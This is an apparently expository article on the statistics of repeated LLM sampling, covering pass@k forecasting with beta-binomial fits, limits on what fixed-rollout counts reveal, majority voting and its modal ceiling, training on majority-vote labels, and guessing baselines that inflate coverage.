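On such axes, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in k multiplies coverage by the same factor. If coverage were 10% with one attempt and 20% with ten, the line would predict 80% with 1,000 attempts and 160% with 10,000. Unlike the exponentiated power law, the line has no upper limit, and in the tests by Kazdan and colleagues it often predicted coverage above 100%.

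Ordinary regression assumes that the points scatter independently around the line and by similar amounts. The pass@k estimates violate both assumptions. They all come from the same attempts, and for a single problem with some successes and some failures, the pass@1 estimate determines all the others. They also differ in precision. With 100 attempts at a problem with p = 0.01, the standard deviation is about one percentage point for the pass@1 estimate and about 48 points for the pass@100 estimate.

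The line may also be the wrong shape, since a power law may fit only at large k or not at all. If a model solves most problems within a few attempts but needs many more for the rest, the early part of the curve mainly reflects the easier problems, and extending it misses the much slower progress that comes later.

### The beta-binomial forecast

A forecast can instead start from the distribution of p across problems. Schaeffer and colleagues binned measured success rates and fitted a scaled Beta distribution to them to estimate the slope of the curve. When Kazdan and colleagues used this fit for forecasting, it put too much weight near p = 0 and consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

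Their own method skips the bins and works directly with the number of successes and attempts on each problem:

1. Choose the problem with the fewest successes so far. If several are tied, choose the one with the fewest attempts, and pick at random if there is still a tie. Make one attempt and record the result.
2. Repeat until the budget runs out.
3. Assume that each problem's p comes from a Beta distribution. The chance of s successes in b attempts is then C(b, s) × B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β), where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). Find the α and β that make the recorded results most probable.
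4. Forecast pass@k as 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

The third step is a beta-binomial fit, which treats no successes in five attempts very differently from no successes in 500, although the measured success rate is zero in both.

The hardest problems get attempts first because easy ones hardly affect pass@k at large k. For a simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues calculated that the ideal number of attempts at a problem is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The ideal number is highest when p = 1/(2k), which is one in 2,000 for a forecast of pass@1,000.

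They tested the method on simulated benchmarks of 64 problems with p spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each forecast of pass@1,000 used 256 attempts in total, an average of four per problem. Taking the square root of their mean squared errors gives these typical errors:

| Method | Equal attempts per problem | Hardest problems first |
|---|---|---|
| Beta fitted to bins | 17.4 percentage points | 5.1 points |
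| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

This test favors the beta-binomial fit, since an even spread is a Beta distribution. The researchers also used real records of 10,000 attempts per problem on MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. They gave each method a small part of the data and compared its forecast with the full record. The new method's forecasts were the closest across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

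Kazdan and colleagues couldn't determine from the real data how much of this improvement came from attempting the hardest problems first. In simulations, this ordering helped most when there were a few very hard problems among many easy ones. It made little difference when most problems were hard, because both approaches then distributed attempts similarly.

Other researchers have adopted the Beta model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) uses it to forecast pass@k for untested combinations of model size and training data. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, predict success on new MATH questions from the text of the question. With a limit of 512 tokens per attempt, putting their predicted p directly into the pass@k formula gave an average predicted pass@10 of 90.1%. A beta-binomial correction reduced this to 52.1%, close to the measured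 51.4%. They had fitted the correction to ten attempts per training question, so the result did not test forecasts for more attempts than the data contained.

### Identical counts, different futures

To examine how much of such a forecast comes from the data and how much from the assumed Beta shape, Singh and Singh (2026) drop the assumption in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. They imagine an evaluator with an unlimited supply of problems who makes n attempts at each and records the share of problems with no successes, one success and so on up to n.

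Suppose each problem is attempted once. If every problem has p = 0.5, half the attempts succeed on average. The same is true if half the problems have p = 0 and the other half have p = 1. Pass@2 is 75% in the first case and 50% in the second, but testing more problems once each cannot show which case holds.

Three attempts per problem leave a similar ambiguity. Take the benchmark with p spread evenly from 0 to 1, and compare it with one where half the problems have p = 0.211 and half have p = 0.789. On both benchmarks, a quarter of the problems have no successes in three attempts, a quarter have one, a quarter have two and a quarter have three. The shares of problems that remain unsolved then diverge:

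| Attempts per problem | Unsolved, p spread evenly | Unsolved, p = 0.211 or 0.789 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 1.0% | practically 0 |

Singh and Singh construct a pair of benchmarks for n = 64, using a longer list of success probabilities for the second. The first benchmark's unsolved share follows a power law, while the second's falls exponentially because every problem's success probability p is at least 0.211.

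Suppose a model makes n attempts at each problem, and let p be its chance of success per attempt, which varies by problem. The share of problems with c successes is the average of C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n−c) across problems. This expression has no power of p higher than p^n, so the success counts determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, but nothing else about the distribution of p. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which includes p^k. The counts determine this share when k is at most n, but for larger k it generally depends on averages they don't determine. One exception is when every attempt at every problem succeeds, because p must then be 1 for every problem.

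Statisticians knew of this limit long before language models. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to assume that p follows a Beta distribution or takes only a few values. Singh and Singh show that the counts also do not determine the power-law exponent, which depends on how many problems have a p near zero. Even if the exponent is known, two distributions with identical counts at n = 64 can eventually differ by a factor of five in the share of problems left unsolved.

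These examples are artificial, so Singh and Singh also measured the ambiguity on real data. They took the success rates from Brown and colleagues' 10,000 attempts per problem and calculated the counts that an unlimited number of similar problems would produce with 16 or 64 attempts each. They then found the lowest and highest shares of problems left unsolved at k = 1,000 that were compatible with those counts.

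| Benchmark and Llama-3 model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 6.7% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
| MATH, 70B | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 71.3% | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts, the highest possible share of unsolved problems is 1.5 times the lowest on CodeContests and over 2,600 times the lowest on MATH with the 70B model. These ratios can mislead a reader who cares about coverage, because the range of possible coverage is wider on CodeContests. Coverage there lies between 22.5% and 49.7%, a range of 27 percentage points. On MATH, the 70B model's coverage lies between 92.4% and almost 100%, a range of under eight points.

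Sixty-four attempts nearly remove the ambiguity at k = 1,000 in all four cases. However, these ranges assume that the evaluator knows exactly what share of problems has each number of successes, which would require unlimited problems. A real benchmark of 100 to 150 problems adds sampling error. A cautious method that uses only the number of problems with no successes in 16 attempts typically puts the unsolved share for the 8B model on MATH between practically zero and 42%.

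### What the limit means for fitted forecasts

A beta-binomial fit assumes a shape for the distribution to fill in the averages that the counts leave open. Singh and Singh do not conclude that fitted forecasts are wrong. The assumption may be good, and it can be tested by comparing forecasts with attempts that the fit did not use, as Kazdan and colleagues did. Success in this test supports the assumption on the benchmarks tested, but the same counts on another benchmark could come from a different distribution.

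Singh and Singh fitted the beta-binomial model to counts from 64 attempts per problem and used it to predict the share of problems left unsolved after more attempts. For 1,000 attempts on MATH, it predicted 8.7% for the 8B model and 4.3% for the 70B model, compared with estimates of 6.6% and 3.0% from the full record. On CodeContests it predicted 72.3%, compared with 68.1%. On GSM8K it predicted 0.001%, which was about 200 times too low.

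The GSM8K error comes from a single problem that the 70B model solved in only 13 of 10,000 attempts. It solved every other problem at least 20% of the time. A Beta distribution that fits so many easy problems assigns almost no probability to one that hard. The error hardly matters for coverage, which is about 99.8% instead of the predicted 99.999%, but it would matter to someone estimating how often a nearly reliable system fails.

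Even the full record of 10,000 attempts per problem can't establish that p is zero when every attempt fails. On CodeContests, the 70B model never solved 87 of the 140 problems. Treating p as exactly zero for those 87 gives an unsolved share of 71.3% at k = 1,000, while a standard correction that allows for small positive values gives about 68%.

The theorem applies only to counts pooled across problems drawn at random. On a fixed list, each problem has its own p, and an evaluator can learn more about it by making more attempts at that problem. With only n attempts, though, the confidence limits for a single problem still apply. The theorem does not directly cover hardest-first sampling, because the number of attempts then varies by problem, but Singh and Singh warn that hardest-first sampling does not by itself remove the ambiguity at large k.

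### More problems or more attempts

More attempts per problem allow direct estimates of pass@k at larger k. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) proves the related result that, with t attempts per item, a researcher can reconstruct the distribution of success probabilities with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Adding problems makes estimates at a given k more precise, but it can't make up for too few attempts per problem.

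For estimating average accuracy, extra attempts at the same problems soon stop helping. Bay and Yearick use a formula from survey research, where several people from one household provide less information than the same number from different households. Attempts at one problem resemble each other because they share its difficulty, even though they are independent random draws. With s for the average success probability, the correlation between two attempts at the same problem is

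ρ = variance of p across problems / [s(1 − s)].

A single attempt at a random problem has variance s(1 − s). Averaging n attempts at that problem gives a variance of s(1 − s)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, because each pair of attempts adds a covariance of ρs(1 − s) in each order. One attempt at each of m different problems would give an average with variance s(1 − s)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of attempts:

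m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

As the number of attempts per problem, n, grows, m approaches 1/ρ. If the success probability p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across problems, its variance is 1/12 and s(1 − s) is 1/4, so ρ is 1/3. Unlimited attempts at each problem then give only as precise an estimate of the average success rate s as single attempts at three times as many problems.

Bay and Yearick estimated ρ at between 0.41 and 0.61 for the two Llama models on GSM8K and MATH. Ten thousand attempts at each of 128 problems therefore estimate a benchmark average roughly as precisely as single attempts at 256 different problems. This limit doesn't apply to finding a correct answer, where further attempts can keep raising coverage.

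It also doesn't apply if the evaluator only wants the model's average on those particular problems. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models five attempts at each of 99 programming problems and examined the common practice of treating each model's 495 results as independent. The resulting confidence intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for estimating the average on the same 99.

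On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repetition added little. Even unlimited attempts would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, and repetition might be more useful at higher temperatures.

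Repeated runs on the same questions are correlated, and ignoring this can make a chance difference between two models look significant. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) notes that in fall 2025 the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index ran the 30 problems of AIME 2025 ten times, but ran MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000 questions, once. Repeating a small test reduces random variation in the answers. But if every run gave the same results, counting each run as new data would make any difference between two models look significant after enough runs.

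New problems can be expensive to write and check, which is a reason to make repeated attempts at existing ones. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, on their benchmark, repeating attempts becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an attempt, and that five attempts per problem are best when it costs about 88 times as much.

The best way to divide a fixed number of attempts among problems depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose that the evaluator can make 12,800 attempts, and that the model's success rate per attempt is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. One attempt at each of 12,800 problems estimates pass@1 with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, but provides no direct estimate of pass@k for any larger k. A hundred attempts at each of 128 problems raise the standard error to about 2.6 points, but allow a direct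 estimate of pass@100.

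## How majority voting works and where it stops helping

Majority voting can choose among attempts when no checker is available. It can also show whether a model gives the right answer more often than any other answer or only occasionally.

### Self-consistency step by step

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The usual practice at the time was chain-of-thought prompting with greedy decoding. The prompt contained solved examples, so that the model would write out its reasoning, and the software always took the most probable next token. Self-consistency keeps the prompt but replaces the single greedy attempt with a vote:

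1. Give the model a few solved examples, followed by the new question. The arithmetic prompts in the 2022 experiments had eight examples.
2. Draw several attempts at a temperature above zero, so that the reasoning varies. The main experiments used 40.
3. Extract the final answer from each attempt and discard the reasoning. For arithmetic, the software took the first number after the words "The answer is".
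4. Count the answers and return the most frequent one.

One test question was to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The greedy attempt did not subtract the last 15 miles and gave 40 miles. Two sampled attempts used different calculations, and both reached the correct answer of 25 miles.

Majority voting can beat greedy decoding because many lines of reasoning may lead to the same answer. For example, one line of reasoning might have a probability of 10% and reach the answer 40, while thirty others have a probability of 2% each and reach 25. Greedy decoding may well follow the first line and return 40. Each sampled attempt, however, has a 60% chance of reaching 25, so 25 will usually win the vote.

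On GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, the method improved all the models that Wang and colleagues tried:

| Model | Greedy decoding | Vote among 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

Majority voting often helped less on other tasks. It raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, then Google's largest language model, only from 79.0% to 80.7% on a set of common-sense questions. Five or ten attempts usually gave most of the benefit.

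Voting worked better with varied reasoning than with varied prompts. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of the prompt's examples 40 times and took a vote among the greedy answers, LaMDA scored 19.2% on GSM8K, compared with 27.7% when it voted over 40 sampled attempts. They also tried weighting each vote by the attempt's length-adjusted probability. PaLM then scored 74.1%, practically the same as with equal votes, because it gave right and wrong attempts similar probabilities.

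Majority voting needs answers that software can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It is hard to apply to essays and programs because two good essays or two correct programs rarely have identical text.

### How votes amplify small differences

With two possible answers and three votes, the right answer wins if at least two attempts are correct. With p for the chance that one attempt is correct, this happens with probability

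p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

If each vote has probability p = 0.6 of being right, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with three votes, about 75% with eleven and about 98% with 101. If p = 0.4, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time with three votes and about 2% with 101. The Marquis de Condorcet's 18th-century jury theorem states that as the number of independent jurors grows, their majority becomes almost certain to be right if each juror is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time.

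The name "majority voting" is slightly misleading, since an answer needs only more votes than any other. When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with far less than half the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of attempts and each of ten wrong answers in 7%. In a vote over 40 attempts, the right answer will win more than 95% of the time.

Now suppose the right answer still appears in 30% of attempts, but one wrong answer appears in 40% and the rest scatter widely. The first few votes help slightly because they screen out errors that occur only once. Three votes raise the chance of choosing the right answer from 30% to about 32%, if the software breaks ties at random. But with 100 votes the chance falls to about 11%, and with 1,000 the right answer practically never wins. Coverage keeps rising with more attempts, and 100 are almost certain to include the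 right answer at least once.

In both examples p is 0.3, so they have the same pass@k at every k. The result of majority voting depends on how often the right answer occurs compared with each wrong one, and p alone doesn't determine that.

As the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, the one to which it gives the highest total probability. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems whose most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling, after "mode", the statistical term for the most common value. Extra votes make a right result more certain on problems where the most common answer is right, but enough votes make a wrong result almost certain on the rest.

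### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

A benchmark usually contains both sorts of problems, and the speed at which their votes settle can differ. Consider yes-or-no questions, half of them with p = 0.85 and half with p = 0.4:

| Votes | Accuracy at p = 0.85 | Accuracy at p = 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 64.5% |
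| 11 | 99.7% | 24.6% | 62.2% |
| 101 | practically 100% | about 2% | about 51% |

After five votes, accuracy on the easier questions is nearly 100% and can barely improve. The harder questions are closer to an even split, so their accuracy falls more slowly and keeps falling after the easier ones have stopped improving.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*. They gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions and varied the number of votes. On 500 claims for the model to fact-check, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes increased from 2 to 1,000. For one claim, the right verdict had a probability of 34% and a wrong one had 56%, so a vote over many answers always returned the wrong verdict. The paper also derives a formula for the best number of votes on two-level benchmarks like the one in the table. For that benchmark, the formula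 gives about four votes, consistent with the peak at three to five.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) counts how many problems voting harms. It tests two small models that had no special reasoning training on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Compared with one attempt, a majority vote among 64 attempts lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B.

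These results are compatible because voting can lower accuracy on a problem by no more than the model's original success probability. If p = 0.1, accuracy falls by at most ten percentage points when voting selects a wrong answer, while if p = 0.4, it can rise by 60 points when the wrong answers are spread across many alternatives. The largest gain Bahuguna found on a single problem was 70 points, and the largest loss was 47. Voting lowered accuracy on a high share of problems mostly because the test was too hard for these models, and this is no reason to avoid voting if only average accuracy matters.

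### The measured gap between coverage and voting

In experiments with up to 10,000 attempts per problem, Brown and colleagues also tested three ways of choosing a final answer: majority voting, taking the attempt that a separately trained scoring model rated highest, and a vote weighted by those ratings. All three leveled off at around 100 attempts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts on MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose by more than 15 percentage points, but the selection method that improved most only went from 40.50% to 41.41%.

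This difference comes from problems that the model solves only after hundreds of attempts. If the right answer appears twice in 10,000 attempts, the problem counts as solved when measuring coverage, but that answer won't win a majority vote.

Bay and Yearick reanalyzed these data for GSM8K and examined another set of attempts, in which the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had tried each of 500 MATH problems 256 times. The table combines the results:

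| Model and benchmark | Attempts per problem | One attempt | Coverage | Selected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 100% | 87% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 10,000 | 27% | 98% | 41% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 88% | 45% |

On MATH-500, majority voting raised the single-attempt score by 18 percentage points, while a perfect checker could have raised it by 61. Its accuracy had almost reached its final level after 64 attempts, so more sampling would not have closed the gap.

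The model gave the right answer in more than half of its attempts on only 20% of the MATH-500 problems. On another 25%, the right answer won with less than half of the votes because the wrong votes were split among different answers. More than half of the problems that voting solved were therefore ones the model usually got wrong. An evaluator who looked only at single attempts, or required a strict majority, would have missed them.

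### Predicting the benefit from two attempts

Measuring a voting curve directly requires many attempts at each problem. For questions with two possible answers, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows how much two attempts at each reveal about this curve, if the evaluator has a test set with known answers.

Let μ be the average success probability and ν the share of questions on which both attempts are right. Since both succeed with probability p² on a given question, ν is the average of p². Three-vote accuracy is the average of 3p² − 2p³, so the only missing quantity is the average of p³. It can't take just any value once μ and ν are known, and Liu derives exact limits for three-vote accuracy:

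- lowest possible: ν + 2(μ − ν)²/(1 − μ)
- highest possible: 3ν − 2ν²/μ

Suppose both attempts are right on 56% of the questions, exactly one is right on 32%, and both are wrong on 12%. Then μ = 0.72 and ν = 0.56, and a majority vote over three attempts will score between 74.3% and 80.9%, which is above the 72% that one attempt scores. In general, three votes are guaranteed to help if exactly one of two attempts is right more than twice as often as both are wrong.

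The same data put much looser bounds on accuracy with very large votes. In this example, accuracy with unlimited votes could be anywhere from 53.8% to 100%. Two attempts barely distinguish a question with p just below 0.5 from one with p just above it, but a majority vote with unlimited attempts always gets the first wrong and the second right. Accuracy would be 53.8% if about 46% of the questions had a p slightly below 0.5 and the rest had a p of about 0.91.

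Liu tested the limits on questions such as whether two questions are duplicates or whether a sentence answers a question. In two settings where small models ran at a high temperature, the lower limits on the gain from three votes were 0.70 and 0.72 percentage points, after allowing for sampling error. The gains measured with a third attempt on part of the data were 3.22 and 4.65 points. In another setting, Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.2 gave two different answers to only about 0.6% of the questions, and Liu could rule out a gain of more than half a point.

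Voting can change which model comes out ahead. With one attempt each, Phi-4-mini at a temperature of 2.0 scored 0.86 percentage points below Llama 3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.2, but it scored 1.04 points higher after a majority vote over five attempts. Phi-4-mini's errors varied more between attempts, so voting could remove more of them.

### What a correct vote reveals about the model

Pass@k depends on both the model's output and the checker's information about the right answer. If a model guesses at random among 1,000 equally likely answers, at least one of 1,000 attempts will be right 63% of the time, but identifying a right attempt requires the checker. A vote among the same attempts would be right only 0.1% of the time.

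A majority vote is chosen using only the model's own answers, and the answer key is used afterwards to score the result. If votes are right much more often than chance, the model must be giving the right answers more probability than any alternative. Its distribution of answers therefore already contained the information needed to pick them out, even if a single attempt was usually wrong. This makes a correct vote stronger evidence of latent capability than a single success among many attempts.

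A model's samples can agree on an answer without sound reasoning. The model may favor that answer because it saw the question in training, or because of a habit unrelated to the question. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes an experiment by Ding in which voting accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 50% to 29% when the options were shuffled, so some of the original agreement had come from the options' positions.

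A wrong majority vote is also weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, the right verdict on the claim had a probability of 34%, so a better way of comparing the candidates might still have selected it.

Agreement among samples is a less reliable guide to correctness than early results suggested. Wang and colleagues found that answers with a larger share of the votes were more often right on GSM8K, and proposed using that share as a measure of the model's confidence. But a model can make the same mistake in every sample. On the GPQA Diamond problems with the most agreement, Bahuguna found that the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Llama's winning answers were less accurate on these problems than on those with the least agreement.

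Stronger models also repeat the same error across attempts, and although repeated sampling can reveal that a model is unsure, it can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. According to Althoubi, Ding found that GPT-4.1's winning answers on GPQA Diamond were wrong 48% of the time even when more than 80% of the attempts agreed, although incomplete records of the model versions make this figure uncertain. Althoubi also cites Tan and colleagues, who studied questions on which all fifteen sampled answers repeated the same error. A method that detects errors by looking for disagreement did slightly worse than chance on those questions.

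### Voting with reasoning models

Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before answering, which makes them more accurate, so voting has fewer errors to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that voting gains on modern models level off early and that accuracy sometimes falls with many attempts. It attributes the decline to noise that extra attempts add on problems the model has already solved. That seems unlikely to be the main cause, because a larger vote is normally more reliable when the most common answer is right. Problems where the most common answer is wrong would explain the decline better.

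Althoubi measured the effect of reasoning using two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Comparing different models would make this effect hard to isolate because they also differ in size and training data. Each model attempted every problem in five benchmarks eight times in each mode.

Wrong answers agreed with each other more often when reasoning was on. On MATH-500, two wrong attempts by the 8B model at the same problem gave the same answer 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. This rate rose for every model on every benchmark, ten comparisons in all. To check whether it rose only because the reasoning mode fails on a different, harder set of problems, Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems where both modes made at least two errors. The rate still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

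Repeated errors hurt majority voting, but reasoning also reduced the number of problems where they could affect the result. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

These effects roughly canceled out on MATH-500, where Althoubi also included four other models. Voting among eight answers added 1.1 percentage points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. But the reasoning models already scored about 95% or more with one attempt, so they had fewer errors to remove. Voting eliminated about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On the other four benchmarks, it eliminated 16% of errors for reasoning models and 9% for the others.

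Voting therefore still helps reasoning models, at least those of this size, though a gain of one point may not justify eight times the compute. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting the votes by signs of confidence on five benchmarks. After correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better than a plain vote in any of the 280 comparisons.

### Using the majority answer to train the model

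If votes are more accurate than single attempts, a model could use them as a substitute for an answer key and learn from its own best guesses. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn a reward more probable. The method repeats these steps:

1. Draw 64 attempts at a problem that has no answer key.
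2. Take the most common final answer as the label.
3. Choose 32 of the attempts for training, and give each a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not.
4. Update the model to make the rewarded attempts more probable, and use the updated model for the next round.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 raised its single-attempt accuracy on them from 12.9% to 40.2%. The same method raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 46.7% to 83.4%. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The model had started barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its votes contained very little useful information.

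Zuo and colleagues found that trained models answered more accurately in a single attempt than the starting model did by majority vote, even though the starting model's votes provided the first labels. In one case the gain was more than 20 percentage points. The labels improved during training because each round used votes by the updated model. Training on one benchmark also improved scores on others, so the models had learned more than the popular answers to the training questions.

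Their second explanation is that a wrong label can still produce many correct rewards. Suppose that ten attempts at a problem are all wrong, and that the most common answer, which becomes the label, appears three times. Those three attempts are wrongly rewarded, but the other seven correctly receive nothing. At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards matched those that the true answers would have given.

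The 92% figure makes the method look better than it is. In the example, 70% of the rewards are correct, but training makes only wrong attempts more probable. An attempt with the right answer would have received no reward. Useful learning must come mainly from problems where the vote is right and carry over to the other problems.

Part of the improvement may also come from something other than better mathematical ability. Most of the models were limited to 3,072 tokens per attempt. In one experiment on the easiest MATH-500 problems, the average length fell from 2,339 tokens to 624 as accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. The starting model had probably run out of tokens on some problems, so learning to finish sooner would have raised its score. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists other researchers' explanations for gains from training without labels, including test questions in the models'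 earlier training data and rewards that raise scores even though they don't track correctness. Large gains from such training therefore don't reliably measure what the model already knew.

The method is also risky because it rewards agreement whether or not the answer is right. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that majority rewards will be useful as long as votes remain more accurate than single attempts in every round. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves, under simplified conditions, that training on a majority reward drives the probability of the initially favored answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong. Adding votes also favors the wrong answer on such a problem, but training changes the model itself, so the right answer may disappear from single attempts as well.

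Experiments have produced such collapses. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), voting accuracy fell sharply for three Qwen models trained with majority rewards on MATH. The collapse was extreme in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), where Qwen2.5-3B gave the final answer 0 to unrelated questions after 846 training steps on science problems. In one attempt it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, and in another it derived the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed, but it still answered 0 both times. Because all attempts agreed, they earned the full reward.

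Here the model's written reasoning still contained the right answers, but they could no longer be recovered by majority vote on its final answers. Agreement is evidence that an answer is correct when attempts reach it by separate routes, but once training has rewarded agreement itself, even a unanimous vote may not be evidence of correctness.

More attempts can prevent only some of these errors. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons for a wrong label. A wrong answer may happen to be the most common one in a small sample, which a larger sample would correct. Or it may be the model's most common answer overall, which generally can't be detected without outside information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds checks with external tools so that a common error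 does not automatically become the label.

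## Lucky guesses and faulty checkers

Pass@k can rise even when a model can't solve the problems, if the answers are easy to guess or the checker accepts wrong ones. Both problems get worse as k grows.

### Answers that are easy to guess

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. A program that picks one of four options at random has p = 0.25, so its pass@10 is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. Its pass@32 exceeds 99.9%.

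Open-ended answers are harder to guess, but many mathematics problems have small whole numbers as answers. Suppose a model answers 2 in 3% of its attempts, whatever the question. It then has a 95% chance of answering correctly at least once in 100 attempts on any problem whose answer is 2.

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, measured how well guessing alone can do on MATH. Their baseline submits the same list of answers for every test problem, regardless of the question. The list contains the most frequent answers in the benchmark's training set, starting with 2, 1, 3, 6 and 5. The baseline's pass@k is the share of problems whose answer is among the first k entries. They compared this with the attempts that Brown and colleagues had recorded on 128 problems.

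A list of 1,000 answers contained the right one for 73% of the problems, and every Pythia model did worse. Pythia-160M needed 10,000 attempts, ten times as many, to reach 57% coverage.

To show how much a model adds to guessing, Yona and colleagues rescale its coverage C using the list's coverage G at the same number of attempts:

normalized coverage = (C − G) / (1 − G).

Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97% with 1,000 attempts, for a score of 0.24/0.27, or about 0.89. A model that only matches the list scores zero, and one that does worse scores below zero.

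They also tried a mixed strategy, which takes ten attempts from the model and fills the rest of the budget from the list:

| Model | Total attempts | Model only | Ten from the model, then the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 | 83% | 83% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | 94% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 100 | 93% | 90% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1,000 | 97% | 91% |

Yona and colleagues suggest that a model either knows the answer, and gives it within a few attempts, or can do little better than an informed guess. The table is compatible with this but doesn't prove it, because a model may properly solve a problem on its 300th attempt even though the answer is also on the list.

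The list also has an advantage because it never repeats an answer, while a model may give the same wrong answer hundreds of times. A model that scores below the list may still have some mathematical ability, but its coverage is not evidence of that ability.

Guessing worked even better on a set of 128 factual questions, where the list overtook all four Google models tested once k was large enough. Its success depended on the number of possible answers. The list beat Gemini Flash on questions about the position an athlete plays, for which the training data contained only 52 different answers, but did worse than Gemini Flash on the type of question with the most answers, 9,608.

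### Reading the reasoning behind rare successes

Researchers can look for lucky guesses by reading the solutions that end in a right answer. Yona and colleagues read ten such solutions by Pythia-12B, the best of the models that scored lower than their list, and found faulty reasoning in nine. One problem asked how far a cyclist had ridden. The model derived 10 = 4x, concluded that x = 5, and gave the right answer, 5 miles.

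Brown and colleagues had found much sounder reasoning when they graded 105 right answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, reading three solutions per problem:

| Success rate per attempt | Problems in the group | Solutions graded | Sound | Unsound | Answer key wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 10 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 29 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 84 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

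In total, 96 of the 105 solutions (91%) were sound. The hardest group is the most relevant to latent capability, but it contains only 12 solutions to four problems with correct answer keys. Solutions to the same problem may also all use the same method.

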